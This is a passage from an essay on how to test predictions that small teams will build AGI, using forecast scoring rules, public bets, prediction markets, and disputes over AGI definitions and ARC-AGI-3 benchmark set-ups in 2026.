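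Doubters need a series of failures to win an argument that believers can win with one success. If the doubters are right, the team will almost certainly fail, but its failure will be only weak evidence that they were right.

A failure counts more against a more confident forecast. Yudkowsky once gave a 95% chance that nanotechnology would arrive between 2002 and 2020. It didn't, and he had given that outcome only a 5% chance, a tenth of what someone who said 50% would have given it. Strong opinions therefore make forecasts easier to test, provided that the forecasters really hold them.

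Yudkowsky has not built a Friendly AI in the 16 years since the LessWrong argument, but that tells us almost nothing about which of the two estimates was better, because both sides gave that outcome a probability of at least 99.99%. A donor who wanted to know whether the chance was worth $100 million or $1,000 would have learned almost nothing by waiting.

The separate factors are easier to check. The commenter with the three factors used 10% for the chance that the world would build AGI fairly soon, and the reader who counted rivals thought it was 80%. If Huang is right that OpenAI has reached AGI, that favours the 80% by eight to one, although the 10% was meant to be conservative and neither person set an exact date. It would also mean that no small team of supergeniuses built the Friendly kind first, so the commenter's estimate as a whole would have failed even though its first factor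 came true.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual way to grade a stated probability is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. For a yes-or-no question, the score is the squared difference between the probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 1, the worst possible.

Suppose the imaginary team fails. The believer, who said 60%, scores (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36. The doubter, who said 1%, scores (0.01 − 0)² = 0.0001. Someone who knew nothing about AI and said 50% would score 0.25 and beat the believer too. If the team succeeds, the believer scores 0.16 and the doubter 0.98.

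The score's main virtue is that forecasters can't expect to gain by exaggerating. A person who really thinks the chance is 60%, and says so, expects an average score of

0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24.

If the same person says 90% to impress investors, the expected score rises to

0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33,

which is worse. Of course, this deters only people who care about their score, and a founder may care more about the investors.

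The Brier score barely distinguishes between very small probabilities. If Yudkowsky's project had succeeded, a forecast of one in ten thousand would have scored 0.9998 and a forecast of one in a billion just under 1, although the second gave success a probability 100,000 times smaller. A logarithmic score separates them better. In base 10, the penalties would be 4 and 9. But when a project fails, no reasonable score can separate two such forecasts by much, because both gave failure a probability close to 1.

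A bad score on one question doesn't show that a forecaster is badly calibrated. Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they call 60% likely happen about 60% of the time. A single event happens either 0% or 100% of the time, so even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who said 60% would look badly calibrated if judged on that forecast alone.

### What would show that someone's odds are wrong

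One remedy is to collect many forecasts by the same person. If someone has called 50 unrelated events 60% likely, about 30 should happen. If only 20 do, that is evidence of poor calibration, because a well-calibrated forecaster would see 20 or fewer only about once in 300 times.

Hardly anyone who has made a small-team claim has published 50 forecasts with dates and probabilities. People who make the claim could start with smaller questions. Keen's robot took five or six hours to learn an Atari game, so Carmack could give odds on whether it will learn one in an hour by the end of next year, and on a few dozen similar questions. The results would show whether he knows how fast his own research is going. His investors need to know other things too, but this is a large part of it.

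They wouldn't show that he is any good at judging his chances of building AGI. During the argument over multifoliaterose's estimate, a critic claimed that estimating orders of magnitude was a skill and that multifoliaterose lacked it. Another reader doubted that a general skill of this kind was the main issue, and guessed that the scientists who did best in a contest of quick numerical estimates wouldn't agree with each other about the chances of Friendly AI much more than other scientists would. That guess is reasonable, because a contest has answers that somebody can look up, and the contestants find out where they went wrong.

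The other remedy is to ask the same question about many teams. If a believer gives each of ten teams a 60% chance and all ten fail, the probability of that result on the believer's view was

0.4<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.0001, or about one in 10,000.

On the doubter's view that each attempt had a 1% chance of success, the chance that all ten would fail was about 90%. Ten failures would favour that view by more than 8,000 to 1, compared with only 2.5 to 1 for a single failure.

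This works well for testing high estimates but badly for low ones. If 40 neolabs all fail, that favours one in ten thousand over 1% by only about 1.5 to 1. About 9,000 teams would have to fail to separate one in ten thousand from one in a billion as clearly as a single failure separates 1% from 60%. These calculations also assume that the teams fail independently, which the neolabs probably wouldn't, so their 40 failures might provide no more evidence than a handful of independent ones.

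No realistic record could therefore test probabilities as small as those in the 2010 argument. One reader thought that nobody had the data to estimate them, "not even to ten orders of magnitude", and that it was best to admit it. This reader argued that donors could still decide, because they need to know only whether a dollar does more good in one place than in another. That comparison is often easier to make, but it can still be too uncertain to guide a decision. A donor choosing between the Institute and a charity that treats tuberculosis has to compare a very uncertain number with a fairly well-known one, and a 100,000-fold error could easily reverse the choice.

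### MIRI's "medium" probability

By 2013, when the Institute became MIRI, Yudkowsky was using the word "medium" to describe its chances, and he thought the case for supporting it rested on that probability. He rejected the argument that people should support a project with a tiny chance of success because the stakes were so high. If a project had only a tiny chance of affecting the fate of the world, he thought, there should be another with a better chance. That year Peter Hurford, a LessWrong contributor, asked how MIRI could know that its chances were medium.

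In this context "medium" meant big enough that nobody had to multiply a tiny probability by an enormous benefit. That excludes one in a billion, and presumably one in ten thousand, but it sets no clear lower limit. Odds of 1%, 10% and 50% could all count as medium, though they range from expecting failure to thinking success as likely as failure. After MIRI failed, a supporter could honestly remember "medium" as having meant 1%.

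It was also unclear what would count as success. MIRI might build a Friendly AI itself, work out a theory that somebody else used, or simply make a disaster slightly less likely. According to Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky said in October 2013 that the builders of a Friendly AI would have to design for safety from the start. He wasn't counting on a technique that could make any powerful system Friendly. He also said that MIRI was trying to gather people who would do research, more than people who would influence others. So if MIRI didn't build the AI itself, its researchers would have to solve the problem, and the builders would have to use the solution from the beginning. Even if each step had a medium chance of happening, the chance of both could easily be small.

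Supporters could have answered Hurford's question with a good record of predicting which unlikely projects succeed. In one LessWrong exchange about Yudkowsky's prospects, the evidence discussed was that Michael Vassar, a former president of the Institute, had praised the founder of Quixey, a search start-up that was then doing well. A commenter replied that he had heard Vassar say similar things over the years about a number of people and projects, most of which "did not become like Quixey". He also asked whether anyone with a talent for predicting success in scientific research had said that Yudkowsky would succeed. A complete list of the people Vassar had praised, with what became of each, would have been some evidence about his judgment of start-ups, but much weaker evidence about Friendly AI.

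## What bets add, and why few of them name a team

A bet would have forced MIRI's supporters to say what "medium" meant. Someone who thinks a project has a 10% chance of success should be glad to risk $1 to win $20 on it, while someone who thinks the chance is 1% should refuse.

A bettor who is wrong has to pay, unlike someone who only states odds. The person on the other side also has a reason to ask what the terms mean before agreeing to them. If the two publish the terms, neither can easily misremember them. According to LessWrong's public list of its members' bets, Yudkowsky staked $25 that physicists' main reference work would contain no conclusive evidence of the Higgs boson in 2014, but the evidence appeared. Barnett and Besiroglu noted at the top of *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* that they had both conceded in 2023.

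### From stakes to a probability

The break-even probability is the probability at which a bet is worth nothing on average to either side. If a person risks an amount L to win an amount W, it is

p = L / (L + W).

*Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* gives a simple example, a bet between Remmelt and Marcus (not the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus). If the AI market crashes by the end of 2026, Marcus pays Remmelt $25,000. If it doesn't, Remmelt pays Marcus $5,000. The break-even probability of a crash is 5,000 / 30,000, or about 17%. They defined a crash as revenues falling below set levels for at least two of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia.

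The stakes give only a limit on what each person believes. Remmelt should think a crash more than 17% likely, but might think it 20% or 90% likely. Even that limit holds only if both are betting for the money.

### "It won't be Eliezer"

The bet that comes closest to naming a small team began in the comments on Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc* (2008). A reader called Unknown described a future in which someone designs a superintelligent AI "without paying any attention to Friendliness" and the world doesn't end. Unknown added in brackets that the designer "won't be Eliezer", and wrote that it would be interesting to hear Yudkowsky's excuses if this happened.

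Yudkowsky offered to take $10 immediately and pay $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if the scenario came true. Unknown sent the $10 with a way to prove later who had sent it, then asked whether it had arrived, in case Yudkowsky denied it in 20 or 30 years. Unknown also admitted to moving very slightly towards Yudkowsky's view, because his willingness to bet was surprising.

Ignoring interest, the break-even probability is 10 / 1,000, or 1%. But if Unknown could have earned 5% a year after inflation, the $10 would have grown to about $27 in 20 years or $43 in 30, which raises the break-even probability to 2.7% or 4.3%.

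It isn't clear whether the aside about Yudkowsky is part of the bet. LessWrong's list gives Unknown's whole sentence as the terms. But in 2017 a commenter called entirelyuseless, who claimed to have paid the $10, restated the bet without the aside. The comment was on a post in which the economist Bryan Caplan announced his own bet with Yudkowsky.

The shorter version is probably right. Unknown's sentence has two more asides, predicting that the first designer will ignore Friendliness and that the world won't end. All three read as comments on a scenario that the rest of the sentence already describes. The choice between versions would also affect who gets paid only if Yudkowsky himself built a superintelligence with no thought for Friendliness and everyone survived. If he built a Friendly AI instead, Unknown would have been wrong about him but would owe him no more money. So although the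 sentence names a builder, the payout doesn't depend on whether he succeeds.

Other readers found gaps in the wording. One asked what would count as an AI and how long the world had to last. Unknown suggested that the AI should be clearly more intelligent than any human and that a week would be long enough. Another asked how Unknown would prove that the designers had ignored Friendliness. A laboratory with even one safety researcher has given Friendliness some attention, so Yudkowsky could reasonably refuse to pay if any of today's leading companies built a superintelligence.

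### Paying the pessimist first

Yudkowsky had asked Unknown whether money would be worth anything in the scenario they were discussing. Most bets on AGI have this problem, because the winner can't collect if AGI kills everyone and hardly needs the money if it makes everyone rich.

The usual solution is for the optimist to pay in advance. In the 2017 bet, Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 at once. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. Under the detailed terms, Caplan wins if any biological humans are still on the Earth's surface, the debt passes to heirs, and the two will agree on another price index if the official one becomes unreliable.

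Doubling $100 over 13 years implies a real interest rate r, where

100 × (1 + r)<sup>13</sup> = 200, so r = 2<sup>1/13</sup> − 1 ≈ 0.055, or about 5.5% a year.

Caplan saw the deal mainly as a bet that real interest rates would stay below that level. In the comments, the economist Scott Sumner asked how it differed from any other loan, since he wouldn't have to repay his mortgage either if the world ended. He thought only the publicity made it more than a loan.

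Sumner's objection is mostly right. If Caplan could have earned 2% a year elsewhere, his $100 would have grown to about $129, so the bet was worth taking if he thought there was at least a 65% chance that Yudkowsky would pay. Accepting it shows only that he put the chance of not being paid, whether through doom or default, below about 35%. He thinks doom is far less likely than that. One commenter thought the biggest uncertainty was whether both sides would remember the bet in 2030 and bother to settle it.

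The bet is even weaker evidence of Yudkowsky's beliefs. He said he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each in 2016, while Caplan had won all of his. Half in jest, he wanted to use Caplan's luck to help the world survive, and he warned readers that the bet didn't necessarily express a firm view.

*I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes a larger bet of the same kind. In 2024 its author, Vasco, gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a group that Colbourn supports. Colbourn must pay back €20,000 plus inflation if he or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027. The real interest rate is about 21% a year, and one critic told Colbourn that borrowing the money would be much better. Colbourn replied that banks wouldn't lend to him because he had no steady income, that money for PauseAI was worth far more in 2024 than in 2028, and that he wanted to show how serious he was.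 Another reader objected to the last reason, saying that when people bet for publicity, it becomes harder to judge what anyone believes from their bets.

Paying in advance also leaves the optimist relying on the pessimist to pay years later. Colbourn had offered to bet up to $250,000 but struggled to guarantee payment. He had heard that a contract secured on his house probably wouldn't be enforceable. An escrow agent would have to be trustworthy and would tie up the money. Locking away €20,000 to receive €10,000 would leave Colbourn with less to spend before the end than if he had never bet. He preferred to rely on his reputation, which he valued at more than the stakes.

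One of Caplan's readers pointed out that $100 over 13 years is trivial next to Caplan's or Yudkowsky's income. But larger stakes increase the temptation not to pay, especially for someone who still expects the world to end soon. Few people have accepted such a bet. Caplan wrote in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that only Yudkowsky had tried to make one with him before Colbourn.

### Long waits and missing judges

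Hanson found a neat way to handle a long wait when he bet Joshua Fox on which kind of AGI would dominate first. Under the terms Hanson published, he wins if it derives closely from emulations, which are computer copies of human brains, and Fox wins otherwise. The bet comes due once human-level machines control more computing power than ordinary people do. The loser then pays whatever $3,000 would have become if invested in a fund tracking the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Neither man has to set money aside in the meantime, and the prize grows with share prices in what may be a very rich economy.

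They bet at even odds, so the break-even probability was 50%. By October 2024, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave Hanson only a 3% chance of winning a similar bet against Matthew Barnett (Barnett, *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*).

Hanson and Fox named no judge. They agreed to cancel the bet if its terms no longer made much sense, for example because people couldn't tell which machines counted as general or as human-level. One reader observed that this arrangement depends entirely on good faith. Cancelling would also favor whoever was about to lose.

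Some bettors use a question on a forecasting website to settle their bets. In *A bet for Samo Burja*, Helm-Burger offered to bet $1,000 against $100 that AGI would arrive within five years, and proposed a Metaculus question as the test. At those stakes, he would expect to gain only if he thought AGI was more than about 91% likely by then. The first person to reply asked him for clearer criteria.

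A similar offer to bet on when superintelligence would arrive led to a longer dispute. A critic imagined a superintelligence that appears in 2027, works quietly and is recognised only in 2030. Someone who had bet on its arrival by 2028 would have been right but would already have lost the bet. Metaculus might also close or reword the question. The person making the offer was willing to choose a later date, and to cancel the bet if the criteria changed, unless both sides wanted to continue.

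This answers the worry about rewording fairly well, but the believer needs more than the arrival of superintelligence to win. Suppose a believer thinks there is a 60% chance that superintelligence arrives in time, and an 80% chance that the site would then survive and recognise it before the deadline. The believer's chance of winning is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, so an even-money bet that looked good at 60% is slightly bad.

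Long Bets, a registry that the non-profit Long Now Foundation set up in 2002, holds both stakes and gives the winnings to charity. It accepts only even odds. Gwern estimated in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* that the money would earn at most 3% a year, compared with 7% in shares. At those rates, if a bet lasts more than about 18 years, even a bettor who is certain to win would raise more for charity by investing the stake and donating later. For a four-year bet, the bettor needs a 58% chance of winning to match the return from investing. Someone who agreed with Carmack's "couple percent" for Keen therefore could not sensibly bet on Keen at Long Bets.

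Private bets can last even longer. LessWrong lists one in which Yudkowsky received $100 in 2012 and must repay $200, adjusted for inflation, in 2112 if, among other things, old age and work still exist. The real interest rate is about 0.7% a year. If he loses, someone else will almost certainly have to pay.

### Why a named team is harder still

There appears to be no public bet or market on whether Keen will build AGI, even though it is a named company with a public target of 2030. Part of the reason is its low chance of success. If a believer gives Keen a 2% chance and a doubter gives it 1%, they could settle on a break-even probability of 1.5%, with the believer staking $1.50 against the doubter's $98.50. Each would expect to gain 50 cents. But if the doubter has to set aside the $98.50 in cash for four years instead of earning 5% a year on it, the doubter gives up about $21 in interest.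 The billion-to-one bet that someone jokingly proposed in 2010 had the same problem, but much worse.

A team also knows more about its own progress than anyone outside it. If an outsider thinks Keen has a 2% chance and one of its researchers offers to bet at 10%, the offer suggests that the team has made progress, and a sensible outsider will decline. In a company of six people, every employee has this kind of inside knowledge. The Information reports that companies have been scrambling to stop employees betting on confidential information, with nearly $10 million bet on OpenAI's latest model. According to *Manifold Predicted the AI Extinction Statement and CAIS Wanted it Deleted*, insiders traded on an unreleased statement about AI risk even though they could win only play money.

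The team can also influence the result. In 2008 a reader jokingly asked Yudkowsky whether giving Unknown's $10 to the Singularity Institute would count as shifting the odds in his own favour. Betting on itself gives a team one more reason to work hard, which is harmless, but an employee who bets against the team would profit from its failure. And if the bet is settled by some easy substitute for AGI, the team can decide the result whenever it likes.

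### Markets on Safe Superintelligence and others

Traders on Manifold, a prediction site that uses play money, have opened several markets on SSI. One of them, *SSI/Ilya ship an AI before July 2026?*, would have resolved to yes if SSI had released any AI model, "even eg chess-playing ai". On 9 May 2026 the price implied a 10% chance, and 30 people had traded. SSI could have met the condition in an afternoon by releasing a small chess program, so the price is better evidence of whether SSI wanted to release anything than of how far its research had got.

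SSI had still released nothing by 14 November, according to FutureSearch's *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026). FutureSearch's own forecasts, which nobody has to back with money, have the same limitation. In its *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026), the estimated chance of any release or announcement in 2026 fell from 38% in August to 8% after a rumoured launch didn't happen. The estimated chance that SSI will have shown the public nothing by the end of 2028 was 42%.

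One market did cover artificial superintelligence (ASI) itself. In *What will be true of the company Safe Superintelligence (SSI)*, mr_mino let traders bet on many statements about the company at the end of 2025. They gave a 37% chance that it would then be "on track to build ASI by 2030". This estimate must date from before June 2025, because traders were still giving a 44% chance that a founder would leave, and one left that month. A poll of Manifold users was to decide whether SSI was on track, so traders were betting on other people's opinion of a company that publishes nothing. For the other statements, mr_mino promised to rule against SSI wherever there was no evidence, so success in secret would have counted as failure.

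Two other markets show how creative people have to be. For a yes, Manifold's *Details of SSI's research and technology will leak to the public* also required the leak to make the big laboratories change their plans. It stood at 37% on 9 May 2026. The Forbes writer who made the prediction will also decide whether it came true. Manifold's *More valuable company in 2040* compares SSI with a rival on price alone. To avoid a 15-year wait, the market can end early if one company is worth ten times as much as the other for six months at any time after 2030.

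Other forecasting questions mostly group small teams into a catch-all category. Manifold's *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?* lists the large companies by name. In November 2025, its traders gave 10% to "another specific company" and 0.7% to universities, non-profits and independent researchers. Metaculus' *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025) stays open until the end of 2075. By 7 June 2026, its forecasters gave "Other" 10.5%, a figure displayed alongside Metaculus' *Major AI lab claims to have created AGI in 2025*. These figures are at best a rough upper limit on the chance that a small team comes first, since "another specific company" could be a large one.

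OpenAI, by contrast, has its own market. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* pays out if OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI, so the company being tested also decides the result. On 3 April 2026, the price for an announcement before 2030 was 44%. Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* covers announcements by any company, public or private, and on 8 June 2026 the price for one before 2031 was 73%. Claims to be moving "toward AGI" don't count in this market, so VERSES's letter about a promising path wouldn't have qualified.

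### Whether founding a company is already a bet

Founders can fairly say that they have staked more than any forum user, since they give up salaries and years of work and will look foolish if they fail. *Betting on AI risk* includes the suggestion that people bet "reputation and time" instead of money. Helm-Burger had quit a well-paid job three years earlier to work on AI safety, and described this as "a bet against the universe".

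But a founder's stake can pay out on many results besides AGI. Suppose a founder gives up $5 million in salary for a tenth of a company that has a 5% chance of selling for $2 billion. The shares are worth $10 million on average, twice the lost salary, even if the company has no chance of building AGI. Such sales are realistic, since Meta reportedly tried to buy SSI in June 2025. When SSI refused, its co-founder Daniel Gross left for Meta's superintelligence laboratory. Slashdot's *John Carmack's AGI Startup Keen Raises $20M* names Gross as one of the two people who led Keen's first funding round, so he has backed two small teams and can profit if either produces anything valuable.

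A stake alone also doesn't show what the bettor believes. FutureSearch reads investments in the neolabs as bets *against* superintelligence, because it thinks a new laboratory can catch up only if language models stop improving. The investors may see them as bets on a brilliant founder. Nobody can prove either reading wrong, because an investment has no worded claim to settle and no opponent.

Founding a company is still some evidence of sincerity, especially when the founder turned down a lot of money to do it. Helm-Burger's sacrifice is more closely tied to AGI than most founders' sacrifices, because he gave up income without describing any shares that would pay off if AGI took decades. He was still betting that AI was urgent rather than that one team would succeed.

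### What a refusal shows

People who won't bet are often accused of not believing what they say. Critics said this of Yudkowsky, who had trouble agreeing with Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, on bets about AI progress. The critics concluded that his theory predicted nothing distinctive about the next few years. His defenders replied that he had spent many hours looking for something to bet on, and that people can be surer of where AI will end up than of how it will get there. Both sides may be right. Someone can sincerely hold a theory about the outcome that gives nobody anything to bet on for years, as Byrnes's theory does for most of the time before the leap.

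A person may also refuse for ordinary reasons, such as having no money to spare, living where such bets are illegal, or not wanting to lend to a stranger abroad for seven years. Somebody who expects AGI to make money worthless would do better to take out a cheap loan than to accept most prepaid bets. One reader of the Colbourn post expected never to find a betting partner, because people with more extreme views on either side would rather bet with each other.

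We learn more from a refusal once the other side has removed these excuses by paying in advance, keeping the stakes small and accepting the believer's own definition of AGI. Even then, how much we learn depends on the odds the believer turned down. Carmack could refuse an even-money bet on Keen and still believe what he has said about its chances. Refusing to risk $1 to win $200 would be harder to reconcile with believing that Keen has a 2% chance of success.

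## Fixing in advance what counts as AGI

A critic can accept a believer's definition of AGI only if the believer has one. In September 2026, two of the most powerful people in the AI industry said that AGI had arrived or was arriving, but neither defined it.

### The declarations of September 2026

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Brockman told reporters that when people look back and ask when AGI was created, "I think it might be about this model", according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When someone asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he said that contracts no longer depended on the term and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to Siegler (2026) in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

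He was even vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said AI would "cross most people's AGI threshold" with either the previous model, Astra or the next one. Earlier in the interview, he had admired Alan Turing for admitting that "intelligent" has no clear meaning and proposing a test instead.

Huang followed on 6 September with a three-word post, "AGI has arrived". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* recounts that Marcus replied within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* noted that this was his second such declaration of the year. In March he had been responding to the podcaster Lex Fridman, who defined AGI as an AI that could start, grow and run a technology company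 worth more than $1 billion. Jacobs (2026), in *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise*, reports that Huang thought this was already possible, and that he then remarked that Fridman "didn't say forever". That definition was weak, but it at least let a critic ask for an example of such a company.

The AGI Society, which is linked to the field's conference and journal, examined both men's statements a week after the launch. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. It then compares Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed over the years. They include:

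- Turing's Imitation Game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation
- the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to create something that its designers can't explain from its design
- the Coffee Test, in which a machine has to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee, as Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* describes it
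- the Employment Test, in which a machine has to do the jobs that people are paid to do.

For the first two, the Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. Nobody had directly tested Astra on several other abilities that researchers count as part of general intelligence.

The Society also warned against combining the abilities of different systems. OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of the two declarations. An internal model more capable than Astra found the proof, and Astra then converted it into a form that a computer could check. The result is impressive evidence about OpenAI, but only the conversion is evidence about Astra.

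Goertzel, who has wanted to build AGI for longer than almost anyone, was using Astra by then. He told Musser that Astra was faster than he was but did nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark.

### Achieving AGI and claiming it

A company can claim AGI without having it, and a small team could have it without saying so. Forecasters sometimes ask only whether a company has claimed AGI, because that is easier to check. For example, Metaculus's question *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?* resolved to no, and it could be resolved from the labs' statements without deciding what AGI is.

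The same question about 2026 would have been much harder to settle. The AGI Society quotes Brockman as saying "For me personally, I do think we're there." But OpenAI's launch materials made no formal claim, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. Someone would have had to decide whether Brockman, OpenAI's president, spoke for the company when he gave a personal opinion at its briefing. Whoever writes the question should specify whose statement counts, and whether "the AGI era" is close enough to "AGI".

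The word "major" also matters, because if Keen had announced in 2025 that it had built AGI, the answer would presumably still have been no, even if the claim were true.

### The expert panel

*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows a term in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its largest partner. For several years, the term meant that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's Charter defined AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, a definition too loose to settle a dispute worth billions of dollars.

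According to documents that The Information described in 2024, the two companies had agreed on a different test in 2023. OpenAI would have AGI once its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Applying this test requires a forecast, because it depends on what a system could earn rather than what it has earned, which an accountant could check. Profit is also a poor stand-in for AGI, because a company might earn $100 billion from products that nobody would call AGI, and a small team might build AGI and give it away.

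In October 2025 the companies handed the decision to outsiders. Microsoft (2025) announced that if OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. Several things then depended on the panel:

| Microsoft's right | When it would end |
|---|---|
| A share of OpenAI's revenue | When the panel verified AGI |
| Use of OpenAI's confidential research methods | When the panel verified AGI, or after 2030 if that came first |
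| Use of OpenAI's models and products | After 2032, with or without AGI |

OpenAI therefore had a reason to declare AGI early, Microsoft had a reason to resist, and neither could decide the matter alone. This was a better arrangement than most people who argue about AGI have had, but the announcement named no experts and didn't say what definition they would use.

The arrangement lasted six months. In April 2026, Microsoft announced new terms under which OpenAI's payments continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (Microsoft, 2026). The announcement doesn't mention the panel. Willison concluded that the AGI clause no longer applied, and Brockman's remark in September that no contract depended on AGI supports this conclusion. So the panel almost certainly has nothing left to decide.

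Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* reports a gap of 129 days between the new contract terms and Brockman's "Welcome to the AGI era." Under those terms, OpenAI gave up nothing by making this claim, and nobody was responsible for checking it. The timing doesn't show that OpenAI changed the contract in order to make the claim, since the companies had other reasons to simplify it.

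In 2025 OpenAI also published a test, GDPval, that comes fairly close to its Charter's definition. It consists of economically valuable tasks from 44 occupations. Tech Trenches noticed that OpenAI left GDPval out of the launch materials. Live Science reported that when the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran its own version, Astra ranked well below the model it replaced. GDPval covers single tasks rather than whole jobs, so a poor result doesn't refute the claim. But anyone who had named it in advance as the test of AGI would have thought that OpenAI had gone backwards.

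### One model with two scores

The most quoted number at the launch was Astra's score of 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. The benchmark therefore consists of small games without instructions, in which a player has to explore, work out the goal and the rules, and plan a way to win. The foundation tested the games on about 500 members of the public, and people can solve all of them.

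*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, gives results for two set-ups. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The adapted one also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations so the model can keep using them. ARC Prize ran both at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model works through a problem before it acts.

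| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did far better in the adapted set-up with its reasoning turned off than in the standard set-up at maximum effort. The best run in the adapted set-up also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

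Both set-ups are legitimate. ARC Prize uses the standard one to compare companies' models on equal terms, and thinks that a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. The adapted one shows what a model can do with the memory its makers designed for it, which Business Standard compares to a person remembering what they have just tried. Live Science reports complaints that rival developers can't use the adapted set-up, but TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that the set-up relies on documented features that any developer can use. Both could be right, since a rival can pay to use OpenAI's model but can't run its own model on OpenAI's service.

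Many outlets, including TNW, mixed the two set-ups. They compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored in the standard set-up. The fair comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still an eightfold improvement. OpenAI already knew how much the set-up mattered, because in July it had published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), about Sol. According to Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 also improved, from about 30% to 99.95%, with different software around it. Astra's 62.7% is about twice Opus 5's original score but well below what Opus 5 scored with the new software, so the set-up can decide which of two companies is ahead.

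Suppose two people had bet in August on whether any AI would score 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of September. Each could now claim to have won. To prevent this, they would have had to agree in advance on both the test and the set-up, including the software around the AI, its reasoning effort and a cost limit.

They should also have named the source of the score and the date for reading it. Before the launch, OpenAI gave reporters a draft that put Astra's score at 98.6%, but its website then showed 99.9%. These match ARC Prize's results for maximum and high effort, so OpenAI may have switched to the better run. But other figures changed too. Astra's rate of making things up on an internal test went from 4.2% to 2% on launch day and later back to 4.2%. The result of a bet on "the figure on OpenAI's website" could therefore have depended on the hour when someone checked it.

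### Lists of tasks

One way to avoid depending on a single benchmark is to list several tasks and require most of them. Gary Marcus has done this twice. In 2022 Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that AGI was likely by 2029, and Marcus offered to bet $100,000 against it. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, set out five tasks, which Marcus had compiled with the computer scientist Ernest Davis:

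- watch a film and say accurately what is going on
- read a novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text
- work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
- turn any proof from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

An AI would have to pass at least three of the tests to count as AGI. Wadhwa, a technology writer, matched the stake, and other people raised the total to $500,000, but Musk didn't reply. Goertzel tweeted that the tests would mark real progress, so at least one person who expects a small team to build AGI found them reasonable.

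Marcus found an opponent two years later in Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had just left OpenAI. On 30 December 2024, they agreed on ten tasks. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027.

| Whose ability the task requires | Task |
|---|---|
| An ordinary adult's | Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions |
| An ordinary adult's | Read a new novel and answer questions about plot, character and motive |
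| An ordinary adult's | Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without made-up facts |
| An ordinary adult's | Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
| An expert's | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases |
| An expert's | Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code |
| The most capable people's | Write Pulitzer-quality books, both fiction and non-fiction |
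| The most capable people's | Write Oscar-quality screenplays |
| The most capable people's | Make paradigm-shifting scientific discoveries of Nobel quality |
| The most capable people's | Turn mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

Both men must approve the judges, who can consult anyone and take months to decide. The judges must determine whether a task is feasible at modest cost, for example $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. A task can therefore count even if nobody has built a system for it. One system doesn't have to do every task, but ten completely separate systems don't qualify.

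No AI has officially completed any of the tasks. Marcus, a sceptic, wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of them. He has a stake in the answer, and there is already a serious case that AI has succeeded at some of the tasks.

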